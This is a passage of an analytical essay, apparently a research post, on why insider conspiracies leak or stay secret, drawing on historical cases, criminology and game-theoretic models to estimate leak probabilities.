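In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, yet the evaluations that decided promotions were all favorable. In *Insider Threats*, a recorded panel from the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, the political scientist Amy Zegart attributes this to the evaluation form the army used at the time. It consisted largely of yes-or-no boxes, and evaluators had nowhere to record a warning unless they wanted to block the promotion. In Zegart's words, "Hasan was not the exception. Hasan was the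 rule." Any other officer with the same views would have passed the same evaluation.

### Why background checks don't settle the matter

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan draw on cases from nuclear plants, armies, banks and bodyguards to argue that it is a mistake to assume people who have passed a background check pose no threat. Checks miss a lot, and Ames, for example, passed lie detector tests. Reliable people can also change or come under pressure. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted employee who had worked for years at a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

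In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan compares vetting checks to snapshots because they record a person's state of mind on one day. This is a serious weakness when insiders' loyalties may be correlated, because a check at entry can compare candidates but reveals little about an event five years later that will change all their minds.

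Pressure can also defeat a safeguard that needs two people. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. If each manager had a 1% chance of helping a thief, the chance of both helping would be one in ten thousand only if their decisions were independent, and the kidnappings gave both the same reason to help on the same night.

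Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders acting together. The database covers only crimes that were discovered, so 10% may be far from the true share. Still, the experts seem to have assumed that insiders turn traitor independently of each other, which would make two at once seem almost impossible if one is unlikely.

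Vetting also tends to get worse as a group grows. In 2014 the US government reported that 5.1 million Americans held security clearances, and Sagan told Stanford News that agencies often use less reliable procedures when they have more people to clear. Similarly, if a plotter recruits the most trusted friends first, the hundredth recruit has a higher q than the tenth. A single average for the whole group then overstates the danger from the first few recruits and understates it from the last few.

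### Sacrifice as a test

An informer can profess any belief, so some groups ask newcomers to give something up. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, used such sacrifices to explain why strict sects thrive despite rules that seem to make their members worse off. He treats a sect as a club whose members provide one another with things such as welfare, schooling and company. People who mean to contribute little would also like to belong to a club full of generous members. But someone with good prospects outside the club loses more by spending years in a seminary than someone with poor ones. If the sacrifice is large enough, only those who intend to rely on the club will make it.

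Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, extend the model to violent groups. In their example, a convoy worth B must pass N checkpoints, each staffed by one militia member. If all N are loyal, the convoy gets through and each receives B/N. Any one of them could instead rob it, keep all of B and take an outside job, but would lose the club's services. The venture fails if even one member defects, just as a secret gets out if even one insider leaks it.

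A member stays loyal as long as a share of the prize, the satisfaction of doing one's duty and the club's services are together worth more than robbery and outside wages. A bigger prize raises the gain from defecting faster than the gain from loyalty, so a club can trust its members only with prizes up to a certain size. Better services and recruiting people with poor outside prospects both raise that limit.

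To test this, Berman and Laitin compared militant groups in Israel, Palestine and Lebanon. They counted Hamas and Hezbollah as strong clubs because both ran large networks of social services. In international attacks from 1968 to 2006, Hamas and Hezbollah killed an average of 5.4 people per attack, compared with 2.3 for the other groups. In suicide attacks from 1981 to 2003, they killed an average of 11.4, compared with 3.3 for the others. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which had much the same theology as Hamas but provided few social services, killed 4.0 people per suicide attack, compared with 7.2 for Hamas. Size doesn't easily explain the gap, because Fatah was large and less deadly.

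This is indirect evidence about secrecy. The comparison rests on two strong clubs, both with generous foreign backing, and deaths per attack depend on explosives and training as well as on loyalty. The model's prediction that strong clubs should use suicide attacks more also failed, at least in part, since Islamic Jihad used them for 35% of its operations, the same share as Hamas. The closest thing to evidence about leaks is a single case, the Jewish Underground of the 1980s. It had an equally murderous theology but provided few services, and Israeli intelligence infiltrated it easily.

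Other studies disagree about whether sacrifice works without belief. In a laboratory experiment, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) found that groups that demanded a sacrifice cooperated better even though their members shared no creed or identity. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, but secular ones did not. A commune has to hold together for years and an experiment for only an hour or two, so the communes seem the better guide to a long conspiracy.

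In the club model, screening out people with good prospects lowers the average chance of defection. But everyone who remains depends on the same services, so they would all have less reason to stay if the services stopped or outside wages rose. Berman and Laitin recommend that governments provide good services themselves, which would have a similar effect because such groups would have less to offer.

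Similarity can strengthen loyalty even in groups that require no sacrifice to join. *Cowards and Heroes* (Costa and Kahn, 2001) found that Union Army soldiers in the American Civil War shirked less in companies whose members were alike in origin, occupation and age. Only about 10% of soldiers deserted, even though the army caught fewer than half of the deserters and seldom executed any. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, loyalty to the group counted about twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion. This is an effect on the overall rate of desertion, and part of it must come from friendships that formed after the men enlisted.

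### The plot of 20 July 1944

Hoffmann (2024), in *Zurechtgebogen und geplündert*, estimates that about 200 people helped plan the coup in which German officers and civilians tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. The wider network numbered several thousand by the same estimate, though many of them probably knew only that certain friends opposed the regime. If each of the 200 planners had independently had a 2% chance of telling the Gestapo, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been under 2%.

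The historical introduction to the plotters' *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944) reports that about 1,500 people were imprisoned and 200 killed in the aftermath of the plot. Popular accounts often repeat much higher figures of 7,000 arrests and 4,980 executions.

Almost all the plotters were conservative nationalists from aristocratic backgrounds, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The July 20, 1944, Plot to Assassinate Adolf Hitler*. Hoffmann calculates that half of the participants were noble, in a country where nobles made up 0.15% of the population. But he also finds that nobles held nearly a fifth of the posts at one of the highest ranks of the SS and that most of the nobility supported the regime. This is evidence against the idea that class loyalty kept the secret, since a title was not a safe reason to trust someone.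 Nobles were prominent in the plot because they held the senior posts from which a coup was possible.

The vetting was personal. A newcomer usually joined because a friend, relative, neighbor or superior had approached him. Someone who has known a man for twenty years can judge his loyalty much better than an interviewer can, and a police informer would find that kind of history hard to fake.

The secret did partly leak. In September 1943 a Gestapo informer named Paul Reckzeh came to a tea party of the regime's critics in Berlin. His visit led to arrests, including that of Helmuth James von Moltke, who led another opposition circle with ties to the plotters. In June 1944 two Social Democrats in the conspiracy, Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, met underground communists whose group contained an informer, and the Gestapo arrested both men within two weeks. Both informers were outsiders whom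 no old friend could vouch for. Despite these leaks, the Gestapo did not learn of the plan to kill Hitler on 20 July.

One plot can't show whether two hundred silent people were each extremely reliable or all depended on the same code of honor.

### When the shared belief breaks

People who share beliefs are likely to take offense at the same things. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, sent the army into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest site, to remove armed separatists. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. Bunn and Sagan recount that she refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her dead. Beant Singh was a longtime guard and her personal favorite, while Satwant Singh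 had joined recently.

Sagan says in the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation panel that the two were cousins and had arranged to serve together. The published guide doesn't mention a family tie, so whether they were cousins is less certain. Either way, Beant Singh's years of good service had been a sound reason to trust him, but they became a much weaker one in June, when the storming of the temple gave every Sikh guard the same grievance.

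Within days of the assault, soldiers mutinied in Indian army units that recruited almost entirely among Sikhs. At one regimental training center, well over a thousand soldiers, most of them recruits, seized weapons, killed the commandant and set off for Amritsar. Most Sikh soldiers stayed at their posts, so a shared grievance did not lead everyone who held it to mutiny. But the mutineers came from a few units and acted in the same week.

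Political belief can fail in the same way. Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 shocked communists who had spied for Moscow because they hated fascism. Ten days later, Whittaker Chambers, who had already left a Soviet network in Washington, named its members to an assistant secretary of state. In Britain, Goronwy Rees, whom Burgess had recruited, broke off contact, but the five Cambridge spies carried on. The American government did very little with Chambers's information for years, so even this leak was slow to expose the network.

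Family members also defect together. One night in August 1995, two brothers who had married daughters of Saddam Hussein fled Iraq for Jordan with their wives. Saddam had trusted the brothers because they were family. One of them, Hussein Kamel, had run the country's weapons programs, and he told United Nations inspectors about them.

In all these cases the common cause pushes people toward leaking, so the correlation hardly helps plotters. A shared ideology can keep everyone quiet in ordinary times but turn many of them against the plot at once after a betrayal. For example, people who joined to save the constitution may all object when they learn that the leader means to abolish it. An estimator therefore has to consider both what the insiders believe and what the plan will require them to do.

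### Candidates who say no

The calculations so far include only people who joined. A plotter has to reveal at least part of the plan to recruit someone, so a candidate who refuses knows about it without having promised anything. If two in three candidates accept, a plot with 10 members also has about five refusers. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking and each refuser a 5% chance, all independently. The chance of at least one leak is then 5% for the members alone and 26% with the refusers included.

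Correlation among the members doesn't affect the risk of a leak from refusers, which also grows quickly with the size of the plot. A hundred members at the same acceptance rate would leave about fifty refusers, with a 92% chance that at least one of them leaks. With ten members, the chance would be 23%. So even if the members were perfectly loyal, a plot that needs a tenth as many people would be much safer from leaks. The 5% chance that each refuser leaks is only an illustration, and the refusers may also be alike.

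The code of the German officer corps made some men unwilling either to rebel against Hitler or to inform on fellow officers who planned to. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein turned the plotters down in 1943, saying that Prussian field marshals do not mutiny, but he did not report them. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the army at home, also knew about the conspiracy and kept quiet. He was willing to join if Hitler was certainly dead, but when he learned that Hitler had survived, he refused and later had the leaders shot.

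Other people who refuse to join a plot disclose it. In November 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired US Marine general, told a congressional committee that a bond salesman had asked him to lead half a million veterans against President Roosevelt. Historians doubt that the scheme ever got far, but what the public knows about it comes mainly from Butler, who had refused to take part.

People who drift away from a plot after joining are in a similar position. Blunt recruited Michael Straight, a young American, at Cambridge in 1937. Straight later lost touch with Soviet intelligence but told nobody in authority until 1963, when he was offered a government post in Washington that required a background check. He then went to the FBI, and his account led to Blunt's confession the following year. Vetting worked in this case, but only 26 years after Straight's recruitment, and it exposed Blunt although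 Straight was the one being vetted.

### Armies chosen for loyalty

Rulers who fear a coup often staff the forces around them with relatives or members of their own ethnic group, as a careful plotter does. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, compared Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three governments put people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or sect in the commands that a coup would need. They also maintained parallel armed forces and several rival security agencies. Coups had been common in Iraq and Syria, but the rulers survived for decades under these arrangements. Because they used all these measures at once, the comparison can't show how much ethnic loyalty contributed to their survival.

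Family ties didn't guarantee loyalty even in those countries. In 1984, while Hafez al-Assad of Syria was recovering from a heart attack, his brother Rifaat moved troops into Damascus to challenge him. Rifaat commanded one of the forces meant to protect the government. The family held on to power for another forty years, then lost it in less than two weeks, in December 2024, when the army largely stopped fighting even though loyalists held its key posts.

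Two studies of Africa look at many more cases. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) uses data on individual ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa and finds that rulers who exclude a group from central government face less risk of a coup by its members but more risk of a civil war. Exclusion removes rivals from posts where they could strike quickly, but the ruler also loses contacts and information among the people left outside. *The Ethnic Army and the State* (Harkness 2016) examines the effects of changing an army's ethnic make-up. Coups become much more likely when a leader starts filling a mixed army with members of one group, or when power passes to someone from outside the group that dominates the army. In both situations, a whole class of officers can see that their careers are at risk, so they have the same reason to act at the same time.

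This evidence concerns soldiers who might overthrow a ruler, and leaking is much easier than staging a coup. But the African studies suggest that choosing insiders by group shifts some of the danger to outsiders as well as reducing it. Insiders become more reliable as long as the leader belongs to their group, while those excluded come to share a grievance.

Selecting for loyalty also means accepting less ability. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler choosing an adviser whom a rival may try to win over. A competent adviser is better at judging whether the rival would succeed, and so knows when betrayal would be to his advantage. A mediocre one can't tell, and stays loyal for fear of backing the loser. Weak rulers, who have most to fear from betrayal, therefore choose mediocre advisers. The paper is theoretical, with historical examples but no statistical test.

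The model has only one adviser, but it suggests that when a plot is failing, competent insiders will tend to see this and reach the same conclusion at about the same time, whereas less able ones will misjudge the situation in different ways. Competence may therefore make betrayals more correlated as well as more likely. Mediocre insiders bring a risk of accidental leaks, since someone who can't judge which side is winning may also be careless with documents. Plotters who need rare skills, as those inside an AI company might, have fewer candidates and may have to accept able people whose loyalty is in doubt.

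## How mutual surveillance and shared fate bind insiders

After vetting, insiders stay quiet partly because they can harm one another and partly because they stand to gain or lose together. Surveillance and shared fate usually make the average insider less likely to leak. They also make insiders' decisions correlated, because everyone's silence comes to depend on the same few people or the same hopes.

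### When insiders watch one another

Suppose that an insider has a 2% chance of leaking if nobody is watching and a 0.2% chance under a competent watcher. In one plot in ten, the watcher is lazy or easily fooled, and the chance stays at 2%. The average insider then has a 0.38% chance of leaking. In a plot with a hundred insiders, surveillance cuts the chance of a leak from 87% to 25%. Most of this drop comes from the lower average chance, since a hundred independent insiders at 0.38% each would have a 32% chance of a leak. The other seven points come from correlation, because a bad watcher leaves everyone in the same plot at 2%. With ten insiders, the chance falls from 18% to just under 4% with or without the correlation.

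The watcher is also an insider who might leak. If the chance of that is 2%, adding the watcher raises the ten-person plot's risk of a leak from 3.6% to 5.5%, an increase of more than half. A leak from the watcher is also likely to do more damage than one from the people being watched. Katyal (2003), in *Conspiracy Theory*, a defense of American conspiracy law, points out that a monitor in the middle of a criminal organization can give the police evidence against people both above and below them.

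The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, had an internal security unit that interrogated suspected informers. DW's *Britain's top IRA spy likely cost rather than saved lives* (2024) reports that a British informant code-named Stakeknife was allegedly one of the unit's leading members. According to the PSNI, Northern Ireland's police service, the British army recruited him in the late 1970s. He worked for the army for more than a decade and met his handlers every seven or eight days on average.

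Those meetings did not usefully expose the unit. The police inquiry into his activities found that the security forces often failed to prevent abductions and murders even when they knew the victims were in danger. The public knew nothing for years, and Operation Kenova's *Final Report* had to urge the government to depart from its policy of neither confirming nor denying who was an agent. Anyone counting public revelations at the time would have concluded that the unit was keeping its secrets. A single case can't show how often watchers change sides, but an intelligence service has an obvious reason to recruit them first.

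Surveillance can also make people more likely to leak. Katyal cites workplace research suggesting that honest employees may become less committed to honesty when they have to take lie detector or drug tests. He also quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who argues that monitoring may secure cooperation in particular acts while making betrayal more likely. The workplace is a poor guide to the size of this effect among conspirators, though, because employees can resign, and a conspirator who fears for his life may keep quiet however much he resents being watched.

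Suspicion also doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a traitor. In the RCMP article *A matter of mistrust*, the researcher Paolo Campana recalls that the FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno crime family under a false name. Pistone said trust was scarce there even among men who had sworn loyalty.

If all the insiders watch one another, the surveillance doesn't depend on any single watcher. But each insider fears the others only because their reports would reach someone with the power to punish. The plot's secrecy therefore still depends on that person, as in Ross's case of subordinates whom a leader has frightened into silence.

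### Who holds information about whom

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, ask how a criminal group should distribute damaging information about its members, such as an address or evidence of a crime. If Bob gives Ann such information about himself, she can use it to punish him if he lets the group down. But if the police catch Ann, they learn what she knows and catch Bob too. The link works in one direction only, so catching Bob doesn't lead the police to Ann.

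The members then repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A member who cooperates loses c and gives everyone in the group, including themselves, a benefit of λ. Since λ is less than c, each member would do better in any one round by leaving the effort to others. But with N members, λN is more than c, so they all gain if they all cooperate. Keeping a secret fits this model fairly well, because staying silent is a strain on each insider but benefits the whole group.

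A member who stops cooperating saves c − λ at once. In later rounds the others stop cooperating as well, and anyone who holds information about him can make him pay a penalty k each time. If m others are cooperating, he will do so too as long as

δ ≥ (c − λ)/(λm + k)

where δ is the weight he gives to the next round compared with this one. Take ten members, with λ = 1 and c = 5. If nobody holds information about him, δ must be at least 4/9, or 0.44. A penalty of 7 lowers this to 4/16, or 0.25. Links therefore hold people who care too little about the future for the others' goodwill alone to hold them. If the members are patient enough to cooperate anyway, or too impatient even for the penalty to work, links bring nothing but danger and the best structure has none.

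Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the danger with four members. The group gains 1 from each link that makes a member cooperate and loses 2 from each arrest. The police have a one-in-four chance of finding A by their own efforts, and the same chance of finding B. If A reveals his information to B, the police may also catch A through B when they would not have found A themselves. This added risk gives the group an expected loss of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.375. That is less than the gain of 1, so the link is worthwhile, and so is one from B to A.

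The police are more likely to find C and D than the first pair, and find each with probability β. The expected loss is 2β(1 − β) if C reveals his information to D, and 0.875(1 − β) if he reveals it to one of the first pair, so the link to D gives the smaller loss as long as β is below 7/16. In general, if the police watch everyone about equally, the best structure is a set of separate pairs or no links at all. If they watch some members much more closely than others, the best structure is a hierarchy around those they watch least, sometimes with a few separate pairs.

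When the crimes themselves attract the police, as drug dealing does, a boss who takes no part in them is unlikely to be arrested and can safely hold information about everyone else. Baccara and Bar-Isaac link this to theories that the Sicilian mafia had a top level of people who knew a great deal and committed no crimes themselves.

They also work out how the police should respond. Watching everyone equally is best if it makes links too risky to form. If it doesn't, the police do at least as well by leaving one member alone and dividing their effort among the rest. The group will then form around that member, and since nobody has a hold over him, he may contribute nothing. The police would have to stick to this plan, even though they will be tempted to go after the central member once the group has formed.

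### What the links do to estimates

In the 2006 model, catching Ann always leads the police to Bob. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac 2008) allows for interrogation to fail. If the police have a chance α of finding each member directly and a chance γ of getting a captive to talk, each member of a pair is arrested with probability α + α(1 − α)γ. With α = 10% and γ = 50%, this is 14.5%. Although the police look for the two members independently, the correlation between the two arrests is 0.64.

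How members are linked doesn't change the chance that the police catch nobody, because a member can be caught through a link only after the police have found someone else directly. The table shows a ten-person group in which the police have a 2% chance of finding each member directly and captured members always talk.

| Structure | At least one caught | At least two caught | All ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
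| No links | 18% | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| Five pairs | 18% | 18% | practically 0 |
| Nine members linked to one hub | 18% | 3.3% | 2% |

Each member of such a pair is arrested 4% of the time. An analyst who knew only that rate and assumed independence would put the chance of at least one arrest at 33% instead of 18%. But if outsiders won't believe in a plot until two people have described it, the links matter a great deal, because two accounts are eleven times as likely with pairs as with no links. Correlation therefore makes a leak, when it comes, more likely to be convincing.

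The model assumes that a group finds its best structure. Real groups grow one friendship at a time, and Baccara and Bar-Isaac acknowledge that a growing group can end up with a poor structure because members can't unlearn what they know. They also find little evidence to test the model. They mention the Sicilian mass trial of the 1980s, where by their count 324 connected people were convicted, and note that such trials have since become rarer. That could mean the mafia has become less connected, or only that judges now prefer smaller trials.

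### What silence means where reporting is dangerous

Threats against insiders also make a lack of reports less informative to investigators. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an official is plotting something, and that a subordinate who knew of the plot would have an 80% chance of reporting it if it were safe. Silence should then lower the investigator's estimate to about 2%. If threats have cut the chance of a report to 5%, silence should lower the estimate only to 9.5%.

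*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game between an investigator, a possible wrongdoer and someone in a position to report him. If the investigator intervenes after every report and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can tell from an intervention that he was reported. He can threaten to retaliate after any intervention, and if the threat works he never has to carry it out. An investigator who is too quick to act on reports will therefore stop getting them.

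Their remedy is to weaken the connection between reports and interventions. If the investigator sometimes intervenes without a report and sometimes does nothing after one, the wrongdoer can't tell whether the other person reported. Retaliating after every intervention would mean punishing people who kept quiet, and someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to stay silent. The investigator has to accept some pointless interventions and some missed chances to act. Counts of reports also become harder to compare, since a fall in complaints after a change of policy may mean less wrongdoing or more fear.

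A field experiment suggests how much people can hide out of fear. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey that asked workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about their supervisors. According to the researchers' account on VoxDev, a development economics website, the survey covered 2,245 workers, who were randomly assigned either to be asked directly or to be offered deniability. In the second group, the survey automatically recorded some answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so no complaint could be traced to a worker's own words. Researchers can subtract the added complaints from the total if they know how many the survey adds.

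When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. When they could plausibly deny their answers, the rates rose to about 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%, increases of 290%, 271% and 45%. The direct questions therefore missed about three-quarters of the physical harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection. This shows that a low number of reports can be mostly a result of fear, but the figures can't be applied to plotters, because these workers were victims with nothing to confess and a survey isn't a criminal investigation.

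Waiting for several witnesses to agree doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model an offender who may wrong several people, each of whom risks retaliation for speaking. If the court adds up the accusations and the penalty is severe, the reports can become almost worthless as evidence. The offender's behavior makes the witnesses' knowledge negatively correlated, so someone who has seen one offense has reason to doubt that others have seen another. Insiders in one plot differ because they all know of the same plan, so two truthful accounts of it should agree.

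### Family, guilt and reward

A group can also bind its members by making them suffer or profit together. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who later testified for the state, lost eight relatives to murder in the mafia war of 1982–84, including two sons and a brother, although according to Campana they had no role in the mafia. The killers murdered more of his relatives after he defected. A group that knows where a member's relatives live can in effect hold them hostage without physically detaining them.

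Shared guilt can also bind insiders. Henry Farrell, writing in the Washington Monthly, recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that one of the most valuable rights in business is the right to be sued, because others can then rely on your promises. Criminals can't sue each other, but two people who know of each other's violent acts can each seriously harm the other. If either goes to the police, his own crimes may come out too.

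*Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013) tested both ideas on police wiretaps of two groups. One was a clan of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, with 51 members and 1,370 recorded contacts. The other was a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s, with 22 members and 295 contacts. For every pair of members, the study recorded how often the two were in touch, whether they were related (in the Camorra's case, whether both were close relatives of the boss), and whether they had shared information about violent acts.

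Ordinary statistical tests would treat the pairs as independent, but one talkative member appears in many pairs. Campana and Varese therefore repeatedly shuffled the members' identities and checked how often chance alone produced a pattern as strong as the real one. Members who had shared information about violence were in touch more often. So were the boss's relatives in the Camorra clan, and extended kinship appeared to play a part in the Russian group. In both groups, sharing information about violence had a larger effect than kinship. The effect held even for work that needed no violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, and for money laundering, where violence does harm.

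The study can't establish whether the trust came before or after the talk of murders. Men who already trusted each other may have been the ones who discussed murders, and their trust may also explain the calls. Frequent calls are also only a stand-in for loyalty, and the data don't show who later talked to the police. The court files do contain some direct evidence of intent. The Camorra boss had every member of a firing squad fire at least one shot, so that none could inform on the others without implicating himself.

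Guilt binds every member for the same reason, which is the important point for estimates. Campana observes that information is compromising only because the state penalizes the act it reveals. An amnesty, or a new law that rewards witnesses, would make talking more attractive to every member on the day it took effect.

A joint reward is a more fragile bond than incriminating evidence. Evidence of a murder remains a threat whether or not the group prospers, but a promised post in a new government is worthless if that government never forms. Insiders who have been promised such posts by the leader all have a reason to keep quiet, and they will all lose it if the plan starts to fail.

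### How plea bargains work against a shared fate

American conspiracy law strengthens the shared fate of conspirators but also offers a way out of it. Two people who agree to rob a bank are guilty of conspiracy even if they never rob it. Under the Pinkerton doctrine, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case, each is also responsible for crimes the other commits to further the plan, such as stealing a getaway car. Katyal describes the system as a form of price discrimination, in which joining exposes members to heavy punishment but those who later help the prosecution receive less.

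In England, such bargains date from about 1130, when the law began to allow an accused person to plead guilty and name accomplices. He received a pardon if the court convicted them and a death sentence if it didn't. Because this tempted few people, England later promised immunity to "crown witnesses" who made an honest effort to help, and suspects often raced each other to become one. Some criminals kept journals of their offenses to make their evidence more reliable.

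The modern practice of trading leniency for testimony is so common that when a federal appeals court briefly prohibited it in 1998, the Justice Department protested that it relied on such witnesses in thousands of cases a year. Most of these deals come after an arrest, so they are good evidence of how fast a group can fall apart once the police are on to it, but much weaker evidence about the first leak. Michael Fortier knew of the Oklahoma City bombing plan before the 1995 attack, which killed 168 people, and warned nobody, though his later testimony about the planning was indispensable in convicting the bombers.

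Katyal argues that the deals also have an effect before anyone makes one, because every member knows that any of the others could inform on him in exchange for a shorter sentence. He compares this with an experiment from around 1960, in which two players each had to move trucks along the same one-lane road. They cooperated much less when each had a gate that could block the other, since the gates reminded them that betrayal was possible. The comparison is plausible but loose, because the players were strangers in a laboratory and, as Katyal concedes, government pressure can sometimes unite a group that defines itself by its opposition to the law.

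Raising penalties without offering witnesses a discount can make the problem worse. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that one way for members to punish each other is to send incriminating evidence to the police anonymously, so the state's penalty also serves as the group's. In the example with ten members, a member must give the future a weight of at least 0.25 to cooperate when the penalty is 7, but only 0.17 when it is 14. Unless the penalty is high enough to stop people from letting each other hold such evidence in the first place, raising it strengthens the group. A discount for witnesses weakens the group because members have less to fear from the evidence they hold against one another.

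### When the plan's prospects change

Let s be the chance that the plan succeeds, as the insiders see it. An insider who keeps quiet gains R if it succeeds and suffers P if it fails. One who confesses pays C, which includes the reduced sentence, the danger of retaliation and the shame of betraying friends, less any relief or reward. Silence is worth sR − (1 − s)P on average, and confession is worth −C. Confession is therefore the better choice if

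C < P − s(R + P)

Insiders differ in how much confession would cost them. If F(x) is the proportion whose cost is below x, the chance that a given insider leaks is

q(s) = F(P − s(R + P))

which falls as the plan's prospects improve. Suppose that R and P are both 10. When the insiders put the chance of success at 60%, the right-hand side of the inequality is −2. Only people who would find confession a considerable relief, perhaps because of a bad conscience or a grudge, will leak. When they put it at 10%, the figure is 8, and anyone who could bear a cost of up to 8 will leak.

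Suppose that prospects are good (60%) in nine plots out of ten and bad (10%) in the tenth, and that 0.2% of insiders leak when prospects are good and 18.2% when they are bad. The average is then 2%, and the correlation between two insiders in the same plot is about 0.15. The table compares these plots with plots whose insiders share no fate and have a 2% chance of leaking regardless of prospects.

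| Chance of at least one leak | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fate | 18% | 87% | practically 100% |
| Shared fate, good prospects | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Shared fate, bad prospects | 87% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Shared fate, all plots together | 10% | 26% | 88% |

Shared fate protects a ten-person plot while things go well, but makes it almost five times as likely to leak when they go badly. The net effect depends on how often plots run into trouble while they are still secret. If more than about 19% of ten-person plots did, shared fate would make them more likely to leak on average. For plots with a hundred insiders, the threshold is 84%, because a plot of that size would probably leak even without shared fate.

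Timing makes the reversal sharper. Prosecutors need a limited number of witnesses, so the first to confess gets the best terms and anyone who waits may find that C has risen almost to P. Fear of retaliation also fades as the leaders look weaker, which lowers C for everybody. Katyal cites work in game theory that describes the same pattern, in which members of a group are more likely to defect if they believe its activities are ending, and one member's approaching departure may prompt others to leave. General Fromm also fits the pattern, since he turned on the July 1944 plotters only after he learned that Hitler had survived.

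The earlier calculations about old secrets used a fixed leak rate for each plot. If the rate instead depends on the plan's prospects, an estimator can rely less on a record of silence, because ten quiet years may show only that the plan was going well. An analyst would learn more from asking what the insiders now believe about their chances than from counting the years.

Insiders may disagree about whether the plot will succeed. People who see only a small part of the plan may go on trusting it long after those at the center have lost hope, and a leader can hide bad news. The two-state example gives everyone in a plot the same s, so it overstates the correlation in groups whose members disagree. A public event, such as the leader's arrest or a failed first attempt, would make their estimates converge again.

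When leaks depend on a plot's prospects, they also tend to expose plots that would probably have failed anyway. Suppose that insiders judge their chances correctly, that any leak stops a plot, and that without leaks 60% of the promising ten-person plots and 10% of the others would succeed. About 10% of all these plots leak, but the leaks prevent only 3.5% of the successes because most leaks come from the less promising plots. If each insider instead had an independent 2% chance of leaking, leaks would prevent 18% of the successes.

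## When insiders wait for or follow one another

An insider who wants a plot stopped may keep quiet in the hope that someone else will take the risk of leaking. Another may be afraid to stand alone and leak only after someone else has. Both are reacting to what they expect the other insiders to do. Hoping that someone else will leak makes each person less likely to do so as the group grows, whereas expecting others to leak too can make leaking more attractive.

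### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. Applied to leaks, it has N insiders who would all like the plot to come out. One leak is enough to expose it, and exposure is worth b to each of them. Anyone who leaks loses c, which is less than b, so a lone insider would always leak. If there are several, they choose at the same time without consulting one another.

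An insider who leaks ends up with b − c. One who waits gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 insiders leaks, and nothing if none of them does. If the others were sure to leak, waiting would be better, and if they were sure to wait, leaking would be better. So if all the insiders behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to stay silent with a chance s that makes the two choices equally good:

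c = b × s^(N − 1)

Solving for s and multiplying the N chances of silence together gives

chance that everyone stays silent = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

Suppose c is half of b. A lone insider always leaks, but two insiders both stay silent 25% of the time, and ten all stay silent 46% of the time. The chance that everyone stays silent approaches 50% as the group grows, so adding an insider can lower the chance of a leak. Each insider's own chance of leaking falls from 50% in a pair to 7% in a group of ten and 0.7% in a group of a hundred.

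The insiders in this game still decide independently, and (1 − q)^N still gives the correct chance of no leak for any one group. But q depends on the size of the group. An analyst who measured a q of 0.7% in hundred-person groups and applied it to a group of ten would predict a 7% chance of a leak, when the true chance is 54%.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Every insider must want the plot exposed, know how many others there are, and stand to lose the same amount by leaking. They must also be unable to agree on who will leak, since otherwise they could choose one person and a leak would be certain. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that if potential losses differ and each insider knows only their own, the chance that someone acts may rise with group size over some ranges and fall over others.

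### When few insiders would leak

Most members of a carefully chosen plot don't want it exposed. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, adds such people to the volunteer's dilemma. A share γ of the population would act if they were alone, and everyone else never acts because the cost to them exceeds the benefit. People know γ but not which of their companions are willing. If γ is low, a willing person can't count on there being another one, and acts for certain as long as

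γ ≤ 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

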